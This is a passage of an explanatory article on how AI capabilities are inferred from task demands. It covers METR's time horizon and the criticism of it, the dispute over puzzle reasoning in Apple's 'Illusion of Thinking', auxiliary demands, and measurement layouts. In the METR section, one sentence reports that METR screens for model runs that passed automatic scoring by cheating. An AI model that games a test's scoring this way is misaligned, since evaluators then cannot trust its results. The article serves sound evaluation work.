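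Lexile measure = 180 × (difficulty + 3.3) + 200

Long sentences and rare words raise a text's measure. Readers are scored on the same scale, and a reader whose score matches a text's measure should understand about 75% of it. The framework's designers could have set this level at 50%, but teachers have little use for a book that a child only half understands.

The equation relies on a correlation between sentence length and difficulty in ordinary books. But an editor who cuts every sentence in half lowers a text's Lexile measure without necessarily making the argument easier to follow, and may even make it harder by removing words like "because". Someone testing an AI model would have the same problem if they shortened sentences to make easier test items.

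### Distances, sizes and times

Physical quantities easily meet the first two requirements because a simulator can report them exactly. Burden and colleagues used 69 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics to infer a navigation capability and a visual capability for each of 68 entrants. The navigation scale runs from 0 to 5.3, the range of distances in the tasks. The visual scale runs from 0 to 1.9, the range of reward sizes, reversed so that smaller rewards have higher values. The entrant Trrrr succeeded 99% of the time and scored at the top of both scales. Its real limits could be much higher, but no task had a reward distant or small enough to test them.

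For images, the same researchers suggest the amount of blur, which leaves less information about the object, or the amount of background clutter, which competes with it.

How long an object stays hidden is a more doubtful demand, because it is useful only for systems that forget gradually. A test of object permanence could hide a ball for 2, 10 or 60 seconds, and longer delays should be harder for animals whose memories fade. But an agent that reacts only to the current image loses the ball at once, and a program that stores the ball's coordinates can find it an hour later. The agent's success rate stays low at every delay and the program's stays high, so neither has a capability that an evaluator could express in seconds.

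### Counts

Counts are just as easy to fix in advance, and success should fall as the number of steps in a task grows. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that chance is 90% for 10 steps and 50% for 69. At 98% per step, it falls to 50% at 34 steps, so halving the error rate about doubles the number of steps the model can complete with a 50% chance of success. This curve is exponential, not logistic, so an evaluator who counts steps should check which shape fits the results.

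The number of carries in an addition can serve as a demand if the model adds column by column, as pupils do. The number of objects to remember is harder to use. A person can store the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 as a single year, so four digits may take up one place in memory. A language model may not have to store the digits at all, because they stay in its prompt. The number of objects is then a demand on the model's ability to find information in a text, and the evaluator should label the capability as retrieval from text.

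Context length, the amount of text a model is given, can overstate a task's demands, since a question about a 400-page report might need only the first page. It would help to record how much of the text is relevant and how far apart the relevant passages are, as well as the total length. Whether length matters also depends on the system's setup, since a system that can split a long document among many copies of a model doesn't need any one copy to process all of it.

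The size of a search space is the number of possibilities that a solver might have to consider. A five-letter anagram has up to 120 arrangements, and a ten-letter anagram has up to about 3.6 million. For a solver that tries arrangements one by one, the size of the search space is a demand. But a program can instead sort the anagram's letters alphabetically and look up the result in a dictionary that lists each word by its sorted letters, and then ten letters are hardly harder than five. The number of pieces in a logic puzzle can mislead evaluators for a similar reason.

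Counts therefore meet the requirements about fixing a value better than the requirement for a reason, because the reason usually assumes a strategy for solving the task. For capabilities like reasoning or social understanding, there may be nothing suitable to count. Evaluators can instead grade each item against a written rubric, which doesn't use models' scores but relies on the grader's judgement.

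### Human completion time and METR's time horizon

The best-known demand in AI evaluation is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, a research non-profit, uses it to measure a model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

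METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successful attempts of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. Each task typically has about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

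The model then attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which it passed the automatic scoring by cheating, and changes the score where necessary. Finally, it fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the strength of the model and β how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, each doubling of length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. The log odds are zero at 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, is 26 minutes.

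These are some of the values METR has published:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

METR has changed its set of tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The value for Opus 4.5 is the one quoted in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher. The newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this update added much longer tasks and that the horizon of the leading models now doubles about every 3.6 months. The models still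 did worse than people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

### Objections to the time horizon

The time a person needs to complete a task doesn't depend on models' scores, so METR can measure it before a new model exists. It is less clear why human time should matter, because a task can take a person a long time for many reasons. METR partly addresses this by defining what counts as one task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. METR therefore seems to want to measure the length of a chain of dependent steps, with human time as a convenient proxy.

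Human time predicts AI success in some fields but not in others. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR's own researchers found only a low correlation between the two on video understanding, where a film may take two hours to watch but a question about it can be easy. They also mention that Mertens and colleagues found human time a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

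On METR's software tasks, human time predicts success well overall. To check whether each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all 26 models. They fitted the curve on some families of related tasks and tested it on others, and its estimates scored better than the straight line's on all 12 of their measures. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

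Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's published horizons with unitless ability estimates from their own model. After rescaling, the two sets were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons matched the ability estimates more closely than they matched the improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore track software ability well even where its minutes and hours are somewhat wrong.

The human times also have problems, especially for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon and does not take the central figure of 12 hours literally. METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the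 tasks it then had.

Errors in the human times also make the fitted curve too flat, so it reaches 80% success at tasks that are too short and, for the strongest models, 50% at tasks that are too long. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that a correction might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. METR also averages only successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for the people who failed lengthens the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the growth trend seems much more secure than any single horizon. However,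 ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the trend too.

A few tasks can greatly change a single model's time horizon. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model had failed all six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and this lowered the whole curve.

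Success rates are also easy to misread. METR explains that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours, always solves around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Jonas Moss describes a related ambiguity in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). An 80% horizon could mean that the model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for its length, which is roughly what METR calculates, or a task picked at random from those of that length. Moss finds that the two horizons can differ by a factor of ten. Someone deciding whether to hand over a new task usually wants the second, because they don't know whether the task is unusually hard for its length.

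The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted these horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than using horizons METR had measured for these models, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

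METR agrees with much of this. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can score them. It has found that agents do worse on messy tasks and when people judge the whole result. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who does not know the project. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. These replies support using the time horizon as a measure of one kind of software work, but not reading a one-week horizon as the ability to do any week-long job.

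### When models fail easy items

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) challenges the logistic curve's implication that a model almost never fails when the demand is far below its capability. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on five kinds of task. For each task they chose a demand that tracks difficulty for people, such as the number of carries in addition, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of the cities in a geography question.

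The models tended to succeed less often as tasks got harder for people. But the researchers found no range of easy items in which users could rely on the models to be right, or on themselves to notice errors. Larger models, and those trained more to follow instructions, improved mainly on harder items. They also gave wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had avoided answering.

An evaluator can allow for such errors by lowering the top of the curve:

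P(success) = (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

If ε is 0.15, the model fails about 15% of even the easiest items. Its capability C still marks the midpoint, where the success rate is now 42.5%. No demand is low enough for the model to reach a 90% success rate, so ε matters more than C to a user who needs that rate.

However, treating these failures as random may hide a demand that the evaluator has missed. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so a short anagram that is easy for people can be hard for a model in a way that the number of letters doesn't capture. If the evaluator measured the right property, success might again fall steadily as the demand increased.

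Later models' success rates fall regularly as tasks get longer, but the models also fail some short tasks. For the strongest models in METR's data, which run to Claude Mythos in May 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that the simple logistic curve fits nearly as well as their flexible ones. The pattern looks less regular in real work. Naam estimates that the best model's METR-style 80% horizon was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. If so, models at OpenAI were still failing one in five tasks that take a person 12 minutes, though some of those tasks may have required project knowledge that the models lacked.

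Repeated attempts help evaluators distinguish random lapses from demands they have not measured. If METR's curve included everything that matters about a task, and each attempt were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Much of the apparent randomness at a given task length therefore comes from stable differences between tasks that human time does not measure. A model that fails a short task once in six attempts may just be unreliable, but if it fails all six, the evaluator should look for another demand.

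## Separating the intended demand from the other demands of a test

An evaluator may miss an auxiliary demand, such as the requirement that the chick want the hidden object, and this can make a capable model fail. A shortcut instead lets a model pass without the capability.

Suppose one model can solve 90% of the logic problems in a test but gets the required answer format right only half the time. If the two are independent, it scores 45%. A second model can't solve any of the problems, but the correct option is usually the longest, and choosing the longest earns it 60%. The test ranks the two models the wrong way round. In general,

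P(success) = ta + (1 − ta)s

Here t is the chance that the model meets the intended demand, a is the chance that it meets the auxiliary demands, and s is the chance that a shortcut works when the proper route fails. A reader can't tell from a single score which of the three produced it.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that language models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another were using a shortcut. In the usual data, a second sentence made up of words from the first often follows from it. The researchers wrote pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models did well on the standard test, but for these pairs they nearly always answered that the first sentence implied the second.

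### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists also distinguish capability from performance, but they call capability "competence". For example, a speaker who gets lost in a long sentence still knows the grammar of the language.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) that AI researchers had neglected this distinction. When a machine fails where people succeed, it may lack the capability, or it may face a constraint that the people did not. Firestone called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or design a different version of the task for each. For example, an image classifier that labels a patch of meaningless texture as a bagel has to choose a label from its list, while a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When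 experimenters asked people to guess which label the machine had chosen for such images, people did better than chance.

Andrew Lampinen later applied the same reasoning to language models. Earlier researchers had concluded that models handle deeply nested sentences worse than people do, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen added a short prompt with examples, large models did better than the people.

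### Auxiliary demands and model size

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether auxiliary demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

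Removing an auxiliary demand does not have to make a test more lenient. Hu and Frank use arithmetic to explain the difference. Larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, whereas putting the same sum into a story changes the auxiliary demands. They tested four capabilities, each with two methods:

| Capability | Task | Higher auxiliary demand | Lower auxiliary demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
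| Reflective reasoning | Resist a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Grammar | Tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one | Answer a question about which is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

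In one reflective problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The lower-demand methods use the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, so the model doesn't have to interpret a question or produce an answer.

The 13 models came from five open families and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. None had further training to follow instructions. For three of the capabilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between methods in log odds. A model that scores 60% with the easier method and 20% with the harder one has a gap of 1.8, and a model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.8. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities directly.

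The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This interaction between size and method was statistically significant for word prediction (p = 0.005), analogical reasoning (p = 0.009) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on two of the tasks at ten points during its training, and the lower-demand methods revealed its abilities earlier.

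Guessing may explain part of the gap on the two reasoning tasks. A model without the tested ability will choose the right one of two answers about half the time, but it will rarely write that answer without seeing the options. The results for word prediction and grammar are more convincing, because word prediction doesn't involve choosing from a list and the grammar test offers two options under both methods. On the grammar test, however, the gap stayed fairly flat in two model families, Pythia and OLMo, whose models did little better than chance when asked about grammar directly.

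Listing the possible answers doesn't always help, either. Hu and Frank cite a 2024 study by West and colleagues in which models generally did better at producing answers than at choosing them. They suggest that the study's deliberately misleading wrong options may have been responsible, in which case multiple choice adds an auxiliary demand of its own.

Today's instruction-trained models routinely answer direct questions, so the particular gaps of 2024 matter less. But a strong model can still fail because of a heavier auxiliary demand, such as writing a very long answer without a mistake. The best-known dispute about AI reasoning in 2025 centred on this possibility.

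### Puzzle size as a demand

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They wanted problems whose difficulty they could control and whose answers were unlikely to have leaked into training data, so they chose four puzzles and used the size of each as the measure of its demand.

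In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

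Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that don't reason at length, and also tested o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A program checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included any illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them a solution algorithm made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning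 capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

The trouble with size as a demand is that it changes the length of the answer. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 and M(1) = 1, which gives 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer:

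| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 per move | Chance of a perfect answer, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. It shows how steeply scores could fall even for a model that applies the right rule and gets only one move in a thousand wrong.

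### The critics and Apple's reply

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the experiments confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. At 10 tokens per move, a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution is about five times as long as the 64,000-token limit. Some models had also written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, several models got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small.

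The river-crossing test had a plainer mistake, since some of its puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original experiments counted every attempt at these versions as a failure.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these items from a revised version, together with all Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They maintained that their main finding holds, since most models failed even the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also showed that the output limit could not explain the Hanoi results. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 required moves, when they had used a small part of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write.

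An early first error is evidence that the output limit did not cause the failure, but a small, steady error rate would also produce one. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes its first mistake at move 100 on average, whether the full solution has 1,023 moves or 4,095. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance slips by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. But the most probable token can be wrong, so occasional errors remain possible at this setting. A steady error rate does not easily explain why a model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it had got past move 100 with 10.

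In the experiment with a supplied algorithm, the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi determines every move, so a model that fails with it has trouble carrying out instructions. Failure on the checkers puzzle is less informative, because the supplied procedure tries possible moves and backtracks when they lead nowhere, and a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

Lawsen's alternative test also has a weakness. Asking for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi removes the demand for a long answer, but it lets a model succeed by recalling an existing program. Such programs appear in many textbooks, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that models have probably seen them in training.

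### Reruns and a different explanation

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model was asked for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. Output length alone therefore does not explain the failures, although splitting a solution into short pieces leaves as many chances to make a mistake.

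The river-crossing results were almost the reverse of Apple's. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of crossings work, and had little trouble with a two-person boat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of this puzzle's demand. Apple had also increased the boat's capacity from two to three when it went from three pairs to four, so its scale of puzzle size combined changes in the number of pairs and in boat capacity.

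Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve a failure of reasoning. They propose that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out relevant earlier text, add up over a long repetitive task. Once the total crosses a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. In a simple case of their formula, with two directions in which errors can occur, accuracy on a task of length c is

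accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. This looks like a collapse, but the noise rate is the same throughout.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, and better than the assumption of independent errors, but failed completely in one case. The good fit shows that a sharp fall in accuracy doesn't prove that reasoning has broken down. Attention errors aren't established as the cause, however, because other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

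In a later rerun, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond some puzzle size, often by more than 50%. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was really reasoning algorithmically and to collapse if it was matching patterns. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the success rate per move to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks, so accuracy falls abruptly as disks are added for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. They also define the collapse point as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, so even a gradual decline has one.

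The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments, so the limits of seven or eight disks may be out of date. The Hanoi results are good evidence that the models tested have trouble with long, exact procedures, but weak evidence about their planning, because the same simple rule produces every move.

### Conflicting claims about reasoning

The puzzle dispute is part of a wider disagreement in which researchers cite benchmark scores as evidence both for and against the claim that language models can reason. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests behind these claims. A supplement to the *Nature* paper describes 12 benchmarks by 18 demands, each of which a language model graded from 0 to 5 using written rubrics. Some demands concern reasoning, and others concern knowledge or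 expression. Separate scales cover extraneous difficulty, such as volume, which rises with the amount of material or work an item involves.

These are some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claim it has supported | Usual level of reasoning demand | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | Models can reason | About 1 | Few |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Models can reason | Low | Few |
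| MATH500 (competition problems) | Models can reason | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science) | Models can reason | About 3 | Specialist knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | Models cannot reason | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | Models cannot reason | 4–5 | Mathematical knowledge, volume |

High scores on easy reasoning items are compatible with low scores on hard ones, so much of the contradiction disappears once the items' demand levels are known. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs is nearly perfect on GSM8K, but scores 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard part. Reasoning demands are mostly at level 3 in the easy part and level 4 in the hard part. A reasoning capability around those levels would account for the drop.

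A harder test does not always require more reasoning. The Diamond questions are the more difficult part of GPQA, but Zhou and colleagues found that these questions mainly require more knowledge and have slightly lower reasoning demands. One olympiad benchmark has a version with numerical answers and another that asks for proofs. Its makers attributed the lower scores on proofs to weak reasoning, but the proofs also require much more skill in written expression.

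In Apple's puzzles, most reasoning demands lie between levels 2 and 4, while volume varies widely. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse mainly to volume. They also describe Apple as claiming that language models cannot reason, which is broader than the conclusion Shojaee and colleagues drew about thresholds.

This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi better than the river crossing, where some models failed on a puzzle whose solution takes only 11 moves. It also rests on a comparison of demand profiles, and confirming it would require an experiment that changed a puzzle's volume without changing its reasoning demands. The ratings can also be questioned. The river crossing is rated as demanding an understanding of other minds, presumably because the story involves jealous agents, but a solver can treat the agents' rule as a purely formal constraint.

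### Rules for designing test items

The disputes suggest that an evaluator should change one demand at a time and hold the others fixed. With the Tower of Hanoi, the evaluator could show a model a position partway through a solution and ask for the next 20 moves, using puzzles with 6, 10 and 15 disks. A second series of tests would keep 10 disks and ask for 20, 100 and 500 moves. If the model's success rate falls only in the second series, the length of the answer is the likely cause.

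*LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks, separates the demands further. Its prompts contain the best strategy, and the model has to write the position after every move, so researchers can tell whether an error came from choosing the wrong move or from losing track of the disks. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and produces a single move, so it doesn't have to keep track of a long history.

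Control items keep the auxiliary demands of a test but omit the demand it is meant to measure. To check whether a model can write 1,023 moves accurately, an evaluator could give it the complete solution and ask it to copy the list with the pegs renamed. Suppose the model passes 60% of these controls and 30% of the real puzzles. If success at planning is independent of success at writing out the moves, and there is no shortcut, the model plans correctly about half the time, since 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. If it also passed only 30% of the controls, the evaluator would have no evidence of a planning problem.

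Controls can also expose shortcuts. If a model scores 60% on a four-option reading test after the evaluator removes the passages, well above the 25% expected from guessing, it is getting some answers without reading them. Evaluators can run the test on simple agents built to pass without the capability being tested, as researchers have done with agents that mimic object permanence.

Finally, evaluators can change surface features that should make no difference, such as names, labels or the order of the options. Raju and Netrapalli randomly relabelled the disks in their Tower of Hanoi test so that a memorised list of moves would not work. A lower score after such a change suggests that the model relied on familiar wording. But in the Hanoi test, the score could also fall because random labels force the model to remember which disk is larger. Evaluators can check for this with a control item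 that tests only whether the model knows the order of the disks.

Following these rules multiplies the number of items and can make a test look less like real work. The rules are easiest to follow when a program generates the items. For proofs or legal advice, an evaluator often cannot raise the demand for reasoning without also requiring more knowledge or a longer answer, and then has to measure those added demands and allow for them.

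### When an auxiliary demand is part of the capability

Removing an auxiliary demand can remove some of what the test was meant to measure. Recognising a correct proof in a list is easier than finding one, so a multiple-choice test of proofs leaves out much of what makes someone skilled at mathematics. Scoring a model by the probabilities it assigns to answers, rather than by what it writes, raises a similar problem if the test is meant to measure practical usefulness, since users benefit only from what the model writes.

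Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models solve the puzzles with a program. They compare it to letting students use software on an integration exam, which would defeat the purpose because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether students understand the method. Lawsen regards a correct program as evidence of understanding, and writing out the long list of moves as little more than typing.

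Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on the construct, as in Messick's example of communicating mathematical ideas. In the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, as Freiesleben describes it, planning a sequence of steps is a reasoning task and working memory is a separate capability. An evaluator who adopts that theory would treat keeping track of the disks as auxiliary to a test of reasoning, but one who wants to know whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided would count it as part of the capability. Both could use the same puzzle, but they would need different controls and could not draw the same conclusion from a failure.

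Evaluators should decide which demands belong to the construct before they see the scores. Otherwise they can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand, or dismiss any success by saying the test was made too easy. Where people disagree about the construct, it is better to report results with and without the disputed demand. A company could then see that a model fails when it has to write out 1,023 moves but succeeds when it can run a program, and decide which condition is closer to the work the company has in mind.

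## Inferring capabilities from demands with a measurement layout

An evaluator who cannot write items that differ in only one demand can instead record all the demands of each item and separate their effects afterwards. Burden and colleagues developed measurement layouts for this purpose. A measurement layout is a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. It predicts an agent's success from the agent's capabilities and the demands of the task instance. Evaluators can also use it to infer the capabilities from a record of successes and failures.

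An agent may fail to fetch a reward that has rolled behind a wall beyond some ramps because it does not understand that the reward still exists, has forgotten where it went, or cannot climb the ramps. If the same agent crosses similar ramps to reach visible rewards and handles similar delays in other tasks, it most likely lacks object permanence. Burden and colleagues call this kind of inference triangulation, and a measurement layout applies it to all of an agent's results at once.

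### The five steps

The simplest published example is the layout for the 69 tasks from the Animal-AI Olympics. Building and using it takes five steps:

1. List the features of a task instance that could affect success. Here they are the reward's size, its distance, whether it starts in front of the agent or behind, and whether it starts to the left or right. These features come from an earlier analysis by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number*.
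2. Posit the properties of the agent that could explain its results. The layout has two capabilities (navigation and vision), a bias towards the left or right, and a noise level for whatever the other properties leave unexplained.
3. Join the features to the properties with linking functions, formulas that turn them into a probability of success.
4. Infer one agent's profile from its own results.
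5. Put the profile and the features of a new instance into the same formulas to predict whether the agent will succeed.

The evaluator chooses the formulas in the third step based on knowledge of the task. Only the values in the profile come from the agent's results, and other agents' results are not used.

### When to multiply and when to add

For a single capability, the usual linking function is the logistic curve applied to the margin, which is the capability minus the demand. Most tasks require several capabilities, so the evaluator also has to decide how they combine.

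In the Olympics, an agent has to see the reward and get to it. The layout multiplies its chances of doing each because the capabilities are non-compensatory, meaning that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. For example, an agent that cannot move will never get the reward, however good its eyesight.

Other capabilities are compensatory. A student who has forgotten a formula may be able to derive it, so strong reasoning can make up for a poor memory. For such capabilities, the evaluator adds or averages the margins before applying the curve. Suppose one capability exceeds its demand by 3 and the other falls short by 3. The average margin is 0, which gives a 50% chance of success, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities (95% and 5%) gives about 5%.

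The evaluator also adds any bias to a margin, so the margin is higher when the reward is on the agent's preferred side and lower when it is on the other.

### The formulas, worked for one agent

The Olympics layout uses three formulas:

navigation factor = σ(N − D(1 + R/2) + B·X)

vision factor = σ(V − Z)

P(success) = (1 − a) × navigation factor × vision factor + a × (1 − S)

Here σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m) is the logistic curve, and the other symbols have these meanings:

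| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | The agent's navigation capability | 0 to 5.3 |
| V | The agent's visual capability | 0 to 1.9 |
| B | The agent's bias, positive for right and negative for left | Any number |
| a | The agent's noise level | 0 to 1 |
| S | The agent's average success on the test | 0 to 1 |
| D | Distance to the reward | 0 to 5.3 |
| Z | Size demand, which is higher for smaller rewards | 0 to 1.9 |
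| R | Whether the reward is in front, to the side or behind | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| X | Whether the reward is left, centred or right | −1, 0 or 1 |

A reward behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away as one in front. The noise level determines how much the prediction from the two capabilities is mixed with a constant, 1 − S.

An entrant called Juohmaru succeeded on 54% of the instances. Its estimated navigation is 2.50, its vision 0.92 and its noise level 0.26. The table shows the calculation of its chance of success for two rewards with a size demand of 0.5. Both rewards are centred, so the bias has no effect.

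| | In front, at distance 2.0 | Directly behind, at distance 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance after allowing for position | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Navigation factor | σ(0.50) = 0.62 | σ(−3.50) = 0.03 |
| Vision factor | σ(0.42) = 0.60 | σ(0.42) = 0.60 |
| Product | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Chance of success after noise | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The noise term adds 0.26 × 0.46, or 0.12, to both predictions, so it accounts for nearly all of the 13% predicted for the reward behind the agent. In effect, the layout predicts that Juohmaru can't reach this reward, except in ways the layout does not explain.

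### How the sampler finds a profile

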